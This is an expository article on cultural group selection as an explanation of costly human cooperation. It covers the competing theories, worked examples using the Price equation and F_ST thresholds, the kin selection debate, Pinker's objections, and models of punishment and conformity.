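# Cultural group selection and the spread of costly prosocial norms

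## What cultural group selection claims

Cultural group selection is a hypothesis about how people came to cooperate in large societies of mostly unrelated members. Its proponents hold that a norm can spread because groups that have it do better than groups without it, even when following the norm is a burden. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, published a formal model of the process in 1985 and later developed it with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Biologists and anthropologists still dispute how much of human cooperation it explains.

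### The puzzle of costly help

People often make sacrifices for others who are not their kin and will never repay them, such as giving blood or money to people they will not meet. In *Explaining human altruism*, Vlerick (2020) discusses laboratory results alongside these everyday cases. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two strangers play once for money, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet a sizable share of players cooperate. In a dictator game, one player receives a sum and may keep all of it, yet many give part of it to a stranger. In public goods games, where each contribution benefits the whole group, many participants spend their own money to punish those who contribute nothing.

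Evolutionary biology has two standard explanations of costly help, and neither fits these cases well. Under kin selection, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964, a costly act can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two parties, exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an act that brings a brother ten units of reproductive success can spread if it costs the helper fewer than five. Strangers have a relatedness of roughly zero, so no benefit is large enough. Under reciprocity, which Robert Trivers analysed in 1971, the helper recovers the cost when the recipient returns the favour. Vampire bats share food this way, but an anonymous donor cannot expect the favour to be returned.

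The difficulty grows when helpers and free riders live side by side, since free riders benefit from others' help without giving any. Darwin recognized this problem when he wrote that the man readiest to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature".

Richard Dawkins, and John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, have offered a rival explanation for the generosity. They argue that human dispositions evolved in small bands of kin and close acquaintances, where helping was advantageous, and now misfire in a world of strangers, much as a taste for ripe fruit now leads people to sweets. Vlerick replies that hunter-gatherers probably dealt with many people outside their own circle, and that donors know they are helping strangers. The second reply is weaker, because people may crave sweets even when they know sweets are unhealthy.

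Cultural group selection starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, define culture as information that people acquire by imitation or teaching and store in their brains, or in books and similar media. Cultural transmission is the passage of that information from one person to another. A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and whose breach draws moral disapproval. An institution is a set of rules, monitoring and sanctions that changes how much people gain or lose by cooperating or cheating. Gossip and taboos can serve this purpose, as can courts and police. The norms that need explaining are costly prosocial norms, which are shared rules, such as fair dealing or fighting for the group, that benefit others at the expense of the member who follows them. Rules of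 pure coordination do not pose this puzzle, because everyone does best by doing what everyone else does and so follows the rule without enforcement.

### From Darwin's tribes to cultural inheritance

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin explained the spread of morality by competition between tribes. He conceded that high morality gives a man "slight or no advantage" over others of his tribe, but argued that more men of good character would give "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". He thought a tribe whose members were ready to aid one another and to sacrifice themselves would defeat most of its rivals.

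Migration is a problem for this account if it is applied to genes. Suppose one tribe has many born helpers and its neighbour has few. In every generation some people marry or move across the boundary and take their genes with them, so the two tribes grow alike, leaving few differences for competition between them to select. Selection within each tribe also makes them more alike, because free riders out-reproduce helpers in both. Vlerick adds that genetic group selection requires groups to die out at a considerable rate and successful ones to split into daughter groups. Most evolutionary biologists doubt that human groups met these conditions. The wider debate over group selection can be heated. In 2010 Edward Wilson and colleagues argued that it explains the sterile workers of ant and bee colonies, and 137 scientists signed a reply.

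Unlike their genes, migrants' customs can change to match those of the society they join. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, describe this as the premise of the whole theory. The population-level evidence for it is fairly good. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, reviewed research on migrants and found that the second and later generations commonly shift, sometimes substantially, towards the values of the society around them. He also found that researchers know little about how individuals make this shift. One possible explanation is conformist learning, in which people copy the locally common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict.

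Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) name several other things that keep groups distinct. Punishment can maintain almost any custom. Learners can use dialect and dress to decide whom to copy. Institutions are hard to borrow because outsiders seldom see the whole system of rules at work, and a new rule achieves little until many people adopt it.

The modern hypothesis keeps Darwin's competition between groups but specifies that it selects among cultural norms, not genes. Darwin did not sharply distinguish genes from culture, but he thought that inborn differences between human groups were small and differences of custom were large. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich add a second stage, which they call the tribal social instincts hypothesis. In their account, competition between groups first shaped the norms. Once groups enforced those norms, people who chafed at them suffered for it and people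 who took to them readily left more descendants, so ordinary selection on individuals then shaped the genes. Vlerick, who defends the same sequence, complains that sceptics such as Steven Pinker dismiss every kind of group selection with arguments that apply only to the genetic kind.

The genetic stage is the less well established of the two. Culture is known to have driven some genetic changes, such as the ability of adults in dairying populations to digest milk, but Richerson, Baldini and colleagues conceded in 2016 that nobody had yet shown this for a gene that affects behaviour. Vlerick argues that dispositions evolved for life inside a group do not explain gifts to distant foreigners, which he attributes to conscious moral reasoning.

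### Three routes by which a norm can spread

Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, distinguish three forms of competition between groups, and the 2016 paper uses the same division.

The slowest form of cultural group selection is replacement. Groups differ in how fast they grow, how often they found new groups, how well they avoid internal strife and whether they win wars, and over time some replace others. A losing group's customs can disappear while its descendants live on, so cultural replacement does not require the slaughter that genetic replacement would. The Comanche of North America, for example, took captives as slaves, and within one or two generations the captives and their offspring had become Comanche.

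The next route is imitation. People tend to copy those who do well, so members of a struggling group may copy a thriving group they have some contact with. In the nineteenth century, German dye makers persuaded provincial governments to support research chemists in the universities, hired the chemists' students and built the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated a market that British firms had opened. After the Second World War, British and American governments, universities and firms copied the German arrangements on a large scale. This institution paid its members well, so it is a better example of imitation between groups than of a costly prosocial norm.

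Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, points out that payoff-biased imitation, the copying of those who do best, will often undermine cooperation when people copy within their own group, because the most successful people there are the free riders. Imitation can spread a costly cooperative norm only if people look to neighbouring groups and credit those groups' success to their norms. They must also be able to see the norm. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of the gangs that share out fishing grounds there, contrasts radio antennas, which any rival crew can notice and copy, with good bookkeeping, which outsiders may never see. Bookkeeping can still spread if gangs without it tend to fold.

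The last route is migration. Large numbers of people leave countries with little civic cooperation and weak rule of law for countries with more of both. If they adopt the norms of their new home, those norms gain followers, while the group they left shrinks and its leaders may borrow foreign rules to keep people from leaving. Hawks reports in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change* that Boyd and Richerson, writing about this route in *Nature*, said they had "only recently tumbled to an obvious idea". Migration can spread one group's norms even though it destroys genetic differences between groups, which is the usual objection to group selection.

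Imitation and migration both depend on people's choices, so neither requires a group to fail outright. All three routes, however, make groups more alike, so the process can continue only if conformity, punishment, accident and invention keep producing new differences between groups.

### Four observations on which the hypothesis depends

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues hold that if cultural group selection is at work in human societies, researchers should find four things:

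1. Culture acts as an inheritance system.
2. Norms and institutions that vary between groups are among the things people inherit through it.
3. Differences in institutions are a frequent cause of success or failure in competition between groups.
4. Cultures, and their norms and institutions in particular, have features that serve the group as a whole.

The first of these has the firmest support. In comparative experiments, chimpanzees mostly reproduce the actions that obtain the food, while children copy everything an adult does, including useless steps. Such copying can be useful because many crafts and customs work for reasons that their practitioners do not understand. Guglielmino and colleagues tested whether 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies were associated with language group, with neighbours who spoke unrelated languages, or with vegetation. Family and kinship traits were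 strongly associated with language group, which indicates descent from a common ancestral culture. This is a problem for the theory of "evoked culture", which holds that all human minds share one repertoire and local conditions bring out different parts of it. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues note that a pattern of descent is necessary for their hypothesis but does not establish it.

The second is hard to settle. Groups plainly differ in how their members treat one another, but the differences may not be cultural. Smith notes that many species, including bacteria, adjust their cooperation to circumstances without any culture. People also adjust theirs in response to cues of anonymity, whether an encounter will repeat, and whether they face rivals inside or outside the group. Two societies may therefore behave differently because each person in them is reacting sensibly to local conditions.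 Conformist learning and individual adjustment would both make people resemble their neighbours, so a measured gap between societies is not enough to distinguish them.

On the third, Smith calls part of the record irrefutable, namely that larger and better organised societies with better technology have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers or Europeans colonised the Americas. But societies can also win such contests through numbers and technology, so a case bears on costly prosocial norms only if it shows that the norms made the difference.

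The fourth observation is the least useful for distinguishing cultural group selection from other explanations. An institution that serves a whole group may have survived competition between groups, but the group's members could also have arrived at it by bargaining, as some game theorists argue.

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports all four points and that, if inherited institutions organise human cooperation, no existing rival theory is likely to be a complete explanation. They do not claim to have measured how much cultural group selection contributes alongside kinship, reciprocity and other mechanisms. Four years later, Handley and Mathew still described the support as mainly indirect and the theory as lacking a rigorous test.

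### Three versions, and what each predicts about altruism

Cultural group selection is difficult to test partly because the name covers more than one theory. Smith distinguishes three, which differ on whether people who follow a group-beneficial norm make a real sacrifice.

That depends in turn on what counts as a sacrifice. Suppose two people share a plot, and one of them puts in 1 unit of effort to grow 3 units of food, which they split evenly. The worker gains half a unit overall, and the idler gains one and a half. Researchers who use multilevel selection, which divides evolutionary change into selection within groups and selection between groups, call this weak altruism because the worker does worse than the idler. Those who reason from kin selection deny that it is altruism because the worker still gains. If all the food went to the idler, the worker would lose 1 unit and both camps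 would call it altruism. Some experimenters use the word more loosely, for any act that brings an immediate loss, including one that a good reputation later makes up for.

Smith's first version, which he calls maladaptive, depends on blind copying. In an example he takes from Richerson and Boyd, members of a religious group help one another, members of a neighbouring group don't, and people migrate between the two. Migrants mostly conform to the group they join, so the groups stay different, and the religious group prospers at the other's expense. Within the religious group, however, the few who drop the religion but keep accepting help do better than the faithful. Because the faithful would have more descendants if they stopped helping, this version predicts altruism in the strict sense that both camps accept.

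Critics have focused on this point. If copying the majority leaves people worse off, natural selection should favour learners who copy more selectively. Defenders can answer that a simple rule may still be useful if it is right about most things, such as how to find food, and wrong only about cooperation. But the experiments that Smith reviews suggest that people do copy selectively. Players in economic games who could learn from others tended to copy the highest earners, who were the most selfish, and cooperation often fell. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) also cites models in which learners who do not conform displace those who do, and others in which conformist learning hinders the evolution of helping. Smith concludes that blind copying is unlikely to explain human cooperation.

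In the normative version, reward, reputation and punishment sustain cooperation. If members punish those who break a norm, and also punish those who decline to punish, then members do better by complying than by defying, and any of several norms can persist. Different groups settle on different norms, and competition determines which groups prosper. This process is called equilibrium selection. Free riders do not threaten it, because they do worse than cooperators in a group that enforces cooperation. On this view, people who follow the norm need not be altruists in either sense. Boyd, in a 2017 work that Smith quotes, expects that "norms maintained by self-interest will tend to be group beneficial" and does not expect people to be altruists. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, two economists sympathetic to group selection, disagree on one point, because they regard punishing others as a sacrifice.

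The version that Smith calls mechanism-neutral leaves open how groups keep their members in line. Peter Turchin and Paul Smaldino, among others, define the process as the spread of institutions that are costly within a group but whose benefits in competition between groups, above all in war, outweigh the costs. Such institutions may be altruistic in the weak sense illustrated by the shared plot without being altruistic in the strict sense.

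The versions differ most clearly in what they predict when competition between groups ends. Under the mechanism-neutral account, costly institutions should decay into simpler, less costly ones, because only competition sustained them. Under the other two, cooperation should persist because conformity or punishment sustains it within each group.

Much of the argument about the hypothesis has been misdirected because it ignores these distinctions. Anthropologists who refute blind conformity have not refuted the normative version, which has become more common in recent work. Defenders have sometimes presented the theory as an explanation of altruism and sometimes as an explanation of why altruism is unnecessary. Bowles and Gintis find altruism among unrelated people everywhere, while the biologist Stuart West and his colleagues find only mutual benefit, but they are often looking at the same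 behaviour.

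## The arithmetic of selection within and between groups

The share of people who follow a norm can fall inside every group and still rise in the population as a whole. In an invented example, two villages have 100 people each. In the first, 80 people contribute to a common store, and in the second only 20 do. A person's success is the number of people who carry on their way of behaving in the next period, whether children, pupils or imitators. Everyone begins with 1 unit of success. Contributing lowers a person's success by 0.2 units and adds 1 unit to the store, which the whole village divides equally, free riders included.

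| | First village | Second village | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Success of a contributor | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
| Success of a free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| Contributors one period later | 128 of 164 (78%) | 20 of 116 (17%) | 148 of 280 (53%) |

Free riders do better than contributors within each village, and the contributors' share falls in both. But most contributors live in the village with the full store and most free riders live in the other, so contributors do better on average across the two villages.

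If nobody moves or founds a new village, contributors reach about 60 per cent of the population after five periods and then decline, because by then most people live in the first village, where free riders are still gaining. If people instead move at the start until half of each village contributes, the contributors' share falls to 46 per cent after one period. The outcome therefore depends on how much the villages differ and on whether anything keeps them different.

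### The Price equation

George Price, a geneticist, published a general way of doing this bookkeeping in 1970 and extended it two years later. Let p be the share of the whole population that follows the norm, and p_j the share in group j. Let q_j be the fraction of the population that lives in group j, and w_j the average success of the group's members divided by the average for everyone. One period later, group j holds q_j × w_j of the population, and its share of followers has changed from p_j to p_j′. Adding up the followers in all groups and subtracting the old share p gives the change in the norm's frequency:

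Δp = (Σ q_j w_j p_j − p) + Σ q_j w_j (p_j′ − p_j)

The bracket is the covariance between a group's success and its share of followers, which is positive when groups with more followers do better. The other sum is the average change inside groups, with fast-growing groups counting for more. A covariance equals a variance multiplied by a slope, so both parts have a simpler form:

Δp = V_B × G − V_W × L

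V_B is the variance between groups in their share of followers. V_W is the average variance within groups. G, the group effect, is the difference in average success between a group where everyone follows the norm and one where nobody does. L, the individual cost, is how much worse a follower does than a non-follower in the same group. In the simplified form, L is the same in every group.

In the two villages, V_B is 0.09, V_W is 0.16, G is 0.8 and L is 0.2. The between-group part is 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 and the within-group part is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.04. Dividing that by the average success of 1.4 gives about 0.029, which is the rise from 50 to 52.9 per cent in the table.

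The equation keeps the same form whatever makes one group do better than another. It applies, for example, in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, where groups grow because people leave poorer groups for richer ones.

### How different groups must be

Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, describes the two parts as a race. A costly norm spreads if V_B × G is larger than V_W × L. F_ST is the between-group variance as a share of the total, V_B / (V_B + V_W), so the ratio of V_W to V_B is (1 − F_ST) / F_ST. Rearranging gives the condition

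G / L > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, apply the same kind of threshold to neighbouring groups. They conclude that selection on large groups is more plausible for cultural than for genetic variation, because neighbouring groups differ more in culture than in genes.

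| F_ST | The group effect must exceed the individual cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

At an F_ST of 0.01, a norm that reduces its followers' success by 1 per cent can spread only if a group of followers does almost twice as well as a group with none. At an F_ST of 1, every group is uniform, so no follower lives beside a free rider and any benefit to the group is enough. The villages have an F_ST of 0.36, so the group effect must be more than about 1.8 times the individual cost for the norm to spread. Their group effect is four times the individual cost.

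For a simple public good the condition becomes shorter still. Suppose each contributor pays c and creates a benefit b that the whole group shares. A group of contributors does better than a group of free riders by b − c, and a contributor does worse than a free rider in the same group by c. Putting these in place of G and L gives b/c − 1 > 1/F_ST − 1, or

F_ST × b > c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, the condition given earlier for help between relatives, with F_ST in place of relatedness. Bowles derives the same result in the supplement to the 2006 paper and estimates that the benefit would have to be more than ten times the cost for most hunter-gatherer groups, whose genetic differences are small.

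The short version holds only if a thriving group can grow or send its surplus members elsewhere. If all the land is taken, altruists compete for territory with the people they help, and the benefit cancels out. Bowles's main model assumes this. Each group stays the same size unless it wins a contest, and it faces a contest with probability k in every generation. The loser disappears, and the winner doubles and splits in two. Altruists matter only because they raise the chance of winning. In the main case, a group made up wholly of altruists wins three contests in four, and a group with none wins one in four. The group effect then equals k, and the benefit b drops out for large groups.

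Bowles also allows members to pool part of what they gain, as foragers do when they share meat beyond the family. Pooling two thirds of it cuts altruists' disadvantage relative to their neighbours to a third. If F_ST is 0.1 and altruism reduces a person's reproductive success by 3 per cent, then without sharing, altruism spreads when a group faces a contest in more than 27 generations out of 100. With two thirds pooled, the threshold falls to 9. Bowles built the model for genes, but its sharing rules are cultural, and they let altruism spread with fewer contests even though they don't make groups any more different.

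### The dispute over kin selection

Biologists have argued for decades about whether multilevel selection is a separate theory, because of its likeness to Hamilton's rule. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner hold that multilevel selection and kin selection are two ways of looking at one process. The algebra supports this view in simple cases. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* splits selection into a between-group part, (b − c)R, and a within-group part, −c(1 − R), where R is relatedness. The two parts sum to Rb − c, the quantity that must be positive under Hamilton's rule. *Price's equation made clear* concludes from this kind of result that the dispute had been "largely over nothing".

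*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that, in both accounts, altruism evolves only if altruists meet other altruists more often than they would by chance. Kin selection describes this as help reaching others who carry the trait, while multilevel selection describes it as members of a group resembling one another and differing from members of other groups.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, disputes the equivalence. He argues that Hamilton's rule always predicts the right direction of change only if one person's cooperation makes the same difference however many others cooperate. Suppose three people can bring in a catch worth 3 units to each of them, but only if at least two of them work. The first worker adds nothing, the second adds 9 units and the third adds nothing, so there is no single benefit b to put into the rule.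 Defenders of equivalence reply that a statistical fit can always produce an average b and an average cost c that make the rule predict correctly. Van Veelen accepts this but regards it as reverse engineering, because the fitted benefit is no longer something an act causes.

He makes the same complaint about the Price equation, which fits a straight line to relationships that may be curved, and the objection also applies to F_ST. Beheim and Bell (2024) show in *Why cultural distance can promote* that the threshold in the table holds for games in which the sacrifice involved in cooperating is the same whatever others do. In a stag hunt, where hunters do best if all go after the stag but each is safer chasing a hare, larger differences between groups still help the better norm. Other games can reverse the effect. A crew of whale hunters needs a harpooner, a bailer and a helmsman, so groups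 whose members all have the same skill gain little, and specialisation of this kind spreads faster when each group contains a mix of skills. When people only need to do the same thing as their neighbours, a high F_ST can leave some groups stuck with an inferior rule. Beheim and Bell also find that in such games the threshold depends on how common the norm already is. Many norms that groups enforce are of this kind, because the penalty for breaking them depends on how many people keep them, so the simple table is at best a rough guide to how they spread.

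Van Veelen also argues that the word "kin" fits people who share a norm only if they learned it from the same teacher, which resembles common descent, and not if they sought each other out because they already agreed. Followers meet followers in both cases, and F_ST measures the result regardless of its cause.

The literature has not settled whether the theories are equivalent. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, 68 of which took a position on equivalence. Thirty-nine of these said that it depends on the case, 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the theories explain different things, 12 affirmed equivalence without that qualification, and 3 rejected it. One of the two authors did all the coding, and a count of published positions cannot show which is correct, but it does show that few studies flatly affirm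 or reject equivalence.

Martins and Nomura also warn, more practically, that splitting a change into two parts does not by itself identify its cause. Suppose the villagers' trait were a sturdy constitution that raised its owner's success by 0.2 and did nothing for anyone else. The first village would still grow faster than the second because it has more sturdy people, and the Price equation would attribute 36 per cent of the change to differences between groups, even though the villages had not competed. A correlation between a group's success and its customs is therefore not enough to show that group selection favoured a norm, even if the equation counts it as a between-group effect, because the norm must have made the group successful.

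None of this bears much on whether cultural group selection happened. As van Veelen points out, most of the evidence concerns how people learn, how similar group members are and how norms affect behaviour, and researchers can study all of it without deciding whether Hamilton's rule is universal.

### Weak and strong altruism

The same algebra shows when a contributor makes a real sacrifice. If a group of n people divides the benefit b equally, a contributor gets back b/n from his own contribution. Altruism is weak if b/n is larger than the cost c, so that he still gains by contributing, and strong if b/n is smaller than c.

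Weak altruism can spread even when people are grouped at random. With groups of n, some will happen to contain more contributors than others, and F_ST will average 1/n. The condition F_ST × b > c then becomes b/n > c, which is the definition of weak altruism. Strong altruism can spread only if contributors are grouped together more often than they would be by chance.

Whether a contributor gains or loses therefore depends on the size of the group. The worker on the shared plot described earlier gained because only two people split the 3 units of food. With three people, he would only get back the 1 unit he put in. In a village of 100 he would get back 0.03 units, so the same rule of "work, and share what you grow" would be a heavy sacrifice. In a tribe of 1,000 whose members had come together at random, F_ST would be about 0.001, and a norm of contributing would need a benefit more than a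 thousand times its cost to spread.

Groups can differ more than chance would make them if members have some say in whom they live with. In his supplement, Bowles considers a large group that splits when one member leaves and picks companions of his own type. Even if he knows the type of only one candidate in ten and guesses the rest, the two new groups will differ as much as if they were random samples of 100 people. That is an F_ST of 0.01, which still leaves a threshold of 99, so choosing companions a little better than at random is a weak remedy for large groups.

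The norms that most need explaining, such as fighting for a people of many thousands, are strong altruism if nothing rewards those who fight or penalises those who shirk. For such norms to spread, either groups must differ a great deal or some arrangement within them must reduce the disadvantage to those who follow the norm.

### Pinker's objections

In a 2012 essay against group selection, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection is a powerful idea because it explains how design can arise without a designer. Genes copy themselves faithfully, mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, and the variants that leave the most copies accumulate. He argues that customs work differently, because people invent them for a purpose and those who adopt them change them to suit themselves. If a lawgiver designs a good institution and a neighbouring king adopts it because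 he sees its merits, the intelligence of the two men explains the result.

Nettle (2020) reaches a similar view from the Price equation in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. The full equation has a further term for changes during transmission, when pupils come to differ from their teachers. Biologists can often ignore this term because genes usually pass on unchanged. Nettle argues that in culture it may matter more than selection, and that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation.

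The increase in contributors across the two villages assumed that everyone who learned from a contributor became one. If 6 per cent of those learners decided that the store was not worth the trouble, contributors would make up 49.7 per cent of the population after one period, and the whole gain from competition between the villages would disappear. The bias could as easily favour contributing. If some people who learned from free riders thought the store a good idea, contributing could spread without competition between the villages.

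This makes the objection serious, but it concerns how much selection explains. The equation requires only that groups differ, that the differences affect their success, and that enough of the differences survive copying, so it can apply even to customs that people design deliberately. If reformers in ten towns each design a rule with great care, which rule people follow a century later can still depend on which towns prospered, particularly if the reformers could not foresee the effects. Where they could foresee them, and the neighbours copied the best rule because they understood it, Pinker is right that selection explains little of the design. As noted earlier, people often copy practices whose workings they do not understand, which weakens his objection for some customs, but less so for a written tax code.

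Pinker also complains that "success" means number of copies in biology but tends to mean wealth or power in talk of successful societies. This is a fair criticism of loose uses of the theory but not of the equation, which counts only a norm's followers. A rich city does nothing to spread its norms if nobody else adopts its customs and its population stays the same share of the total.

Pinker's last charge is that applying group selection to culture adds nothing to ordinary history. Historians already knew that some states conquered others, partly because of morale and organisation. The arithmetic adds claims that can be tested. A historian may write that one city defeated another because its citizens were readier to die for it. That account could be true even if the two cities had been equally ready until the week before the battle, or if readiness had been declining in the victorious city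 for generations. If cultural group selection spread the norm, the cities must have differed in it for some time, the difference must have helped decide the war, and the advantage must have outweighed whatever brave citizens lost to cautious ones at home. Where nobody has evidence on any of these claims, calling the war an instance of cultural group selection adds little to the historian's description, and Pinker's charge holds.

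## Models of how punishment and copying hold a norm in place

The Price equation takes as given the differences between groups and the loss to those who follow a norm. Most models of cultural group selection explain both with penalties, because reciprocity works poorly in large groups. A member who stops helping because of a free rider also hurts everyone who did help. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, cite an earlier model in which natural selection was unlikely to favour reciprocal cooperation in groups of more than about ten unrelated people.

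### Penalties can hold almost any rule in place

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, considered penalties that fall on the offender alone. Imagine a village of 100 people with a rule that everyone works some days each year for a common store, at a cost of 10 units each. Everyone draws on the store equally, so a villager who shirks saves his 10 units and loses only a hundredth of what his work would have added. Now suppose that some villagers each fine every shirker 0.25 units. If 20 villagers do this, a shirker pays 5 units and still comes out ahead. If 60 do it, he pays 15 and would have done better to work. The break-even point is

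share of punishers needed = cost of complying / (size of group × fine) = 10 / (100 × 0.25) = 40 per cent

Above 40 per cent, villagers who copy the better off will copy the workers, and below it they will copy the shirkers. A working village will go on working as long as the fining continues, and a village where nobody fines will go on shirking.

This calculation does not include the value of the store. A rule that everyone must wear a heavy headdress to market would last just as well if obeying it cost 10 units and the same fines applied. Boyd and Richerson found that what they call moralistic strategies, in which people obey a rule, punish those who break it and punish those who fail to punish, can sustain any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Punishment therefore explains why a norm persists but not why so many norms are useful. Equilibrium selection between groups,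 described earlier, is meant to explain their usefulness. People may also punish more selectively than the model allows, since *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports that they do not punish others merely for departing from common behaviour.

### Why migration need not make groups alike

Suppose a neighbouring village has no such rule and a few people move in each direction every year. A shirker who moves to the village with the rule saves 10 units by not working but pays up to 25 in fines, so he has good reason to copy his new neighbours. A worker who moves the other way gives up 10 units a year with no fines to avoid, and soon stops working. Migration makes the villages alike only if newcomers arrive faster than they adopt local habits. Natural selection on genes is usually too slow, relative to migration, to keep neighbouring groups different in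 the same way.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated these opposing effects of copying and mixing in 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups started with one rule and half with another, and each rule earned people more where it was common. In every period each person compared himself with someone else, one time in fifty with someone from another group, and was more likely to copy a person who earned more. F_ST fell from 1 to about 0.2 when earnings had only a slight influence on copying, but settled at about 0.8 when they had a strong influence, because almost every group stayed close to uniform. By the simple threshold given earlier, which is a rough guide to norms of this kind, a norm would need a group effect four times the individual cost at an F_ST of 0.2 but only a quarter of that cost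 at 0.8.

Group size affects how much members resemble one another only when copying is weak. Members are then alike because some of them happened to learn from the same person, which becomes less likely as the group grows. When copying is strong, they are alike because anyone who differs does badly, which is as true of 10,000 people as of 100.

### Who pays for the punishing

If fining one shirker costs a villager 0.1 units, a person who works but never fines anyone earns slightly more than the punishers, and people who copy the successful will copy him. As these second-order free riders multiply, fining declines, and once fewer than 40 villagers fine, the work stops too. Fining the people who do not fine creates the same problem, because imposing those fines is also costly.

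Theorists had usually avoided the difficulty by assuming that a state does the punishing, that punishing costs nothing, or that people punish non-punishers, those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd reject all three assumptions because cooperation is older than the state, any attempt to hurt someone has some cost, and the endless series "seems like a mathematical trick".

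Their own solution relies on punishers having little to do where almost everyone works. Suppose each villager intends to work but fails to one year in a thousand. The village then has a shirker about one year in ten, and fining shirkers costs each villager an average of 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 units a year, a thousandth of the cost of working. Fining those who failed to fine is rarer still, because it takes two lapses in succession.

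A slight tendency to conform is enough to overcome so small a temptation. In the model, people give weight a to how common a practice is and weight 1 − a to how well its followers do. For the practice of punishing in round i to remain common, a must exceed roughly

(e × k / f) × (N × e)^(i − 1)

where e is the rate of lapses, k the cost of imposing a fine, f the fine and N the size of the group. In the village the thresholds are:

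| Practice, when nearly everyone follows it | Units a person saves by dropping it | Weight on common behaviour needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Working, if nobody fines shirkers | 10 | more than 0.5 |
| Fining shirkers | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Fining those who did not fine shirkers | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

Henrich and Boyd rule out a weight on conformity above one half, because no new practice could then spread, however good it was. The other two weights are tiny. Conformity has to sustain only the last round of punishment, because people do better by fining shirkers if most others fine those who fail to, and do better by working if most others fine shirkers.

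People can keep working even when the fine for shirking is less than the cost of working. If working cost 10 units and the fine were 9, shirkers would be 1 unit better off, but a weight of about 0.09 on copying common behaviour would still keep people at work. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of the penalties would lead them to.

The argument works less well in large groups. Extra rounds reduce the conformity needed only if N × e is below 1. In a tribe of 10,000 with the same rate of lapses, about ten people would shirk every year, so further rounds would make little difference. The first threshold would still be 0.0004, but in the model every member sees and fines every shirker, which is hard to imagine in a tribe of that size.

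Competition between groups can also take the place of conformity in sustaining punishment. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) models a population of shirkers, workers who never punish, and workers who punish shirkers. Groups occasionally come into conflict, the group with more workers is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The model starts from the same asymmetry. A worker is 10 units worse off than an unpunished shirker however few shirkers there are, while a punisher's disadvantage shrinks as shirkers become rare. Even modest competition between groups may therefore be enough to sustain punishment.

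Laurent Lehmann and colleagues suspected that this result depended on people acquiring the habits of working and punishing as a pair. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich therefore reran the model with 128 groups of 128 people, in which each person copied one individual's choice about working and another's choice about punishing. One group began with high levels of both. After 1,000 periods, about 90 per cent of the whole population worked and about 40 per cent punished. In a comparison run with weaker copying, about 30 per cent worked and almost nobody punished. Boyd and colleagues credit the strength of copying, but the first run also had ten times as much conflict between groups and ten times as many random changes of behaviour. The comparison therefore shows that these forces together must be strong relative to migration, but not how much each contributed.

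Some solutions require no competition between groups. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, point out that earlier models usually oblige punishers to act against every free rider and give free riders no chance to reform. In their simulations, people may punish only some of the time, and a punished free rider may cooperate later, which benefits the whole group, including the punisher. Selection on individuals then favoured punishing even in sizeable groups. Cosmides and Tooby, whose rival explanation of human generosity was discussed earlier, co-wrote the paper.

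Boyd, Gintis and Bowles proposed in 2010 that people punish collectively. In their model, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, punishers act only if enough others are willing to join in, so nobody bears the cost alone. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) adds the option of staying out of the common project.

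If punishing benefits the individual who does it, as Krasnow and colleagues maintain, the second-order problem is no longer a reason to believe in cultural group selection. But punishment could still sustain many different rules, so theorists would still have to explain why useful ones are common.

### How a norm spreads from the group that has it

The force that keeps groups different also makes it hard for a good norm to spread. Boyd and colleagues modeled a useful norm that was common in one group and absent elsewhere. When copying was strong and people chose whom to copy from any group, the norm did not spread. Outsiders imitated members of the successful group, but they then broke their own group's rule, did badly and gave up the new norm.

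A norm can spread when groups without it die out. Boyd and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 1,000 people in which a group wholly without the norm had a 1.5 per cent chance of dying out each year. When a group died out, settlers from a single surviving group took over its land. The norm spread from one group through the population within 500 simulated years. The extinction rate limits how fast this happens, since a group without the norm would survive for 67 years on average.

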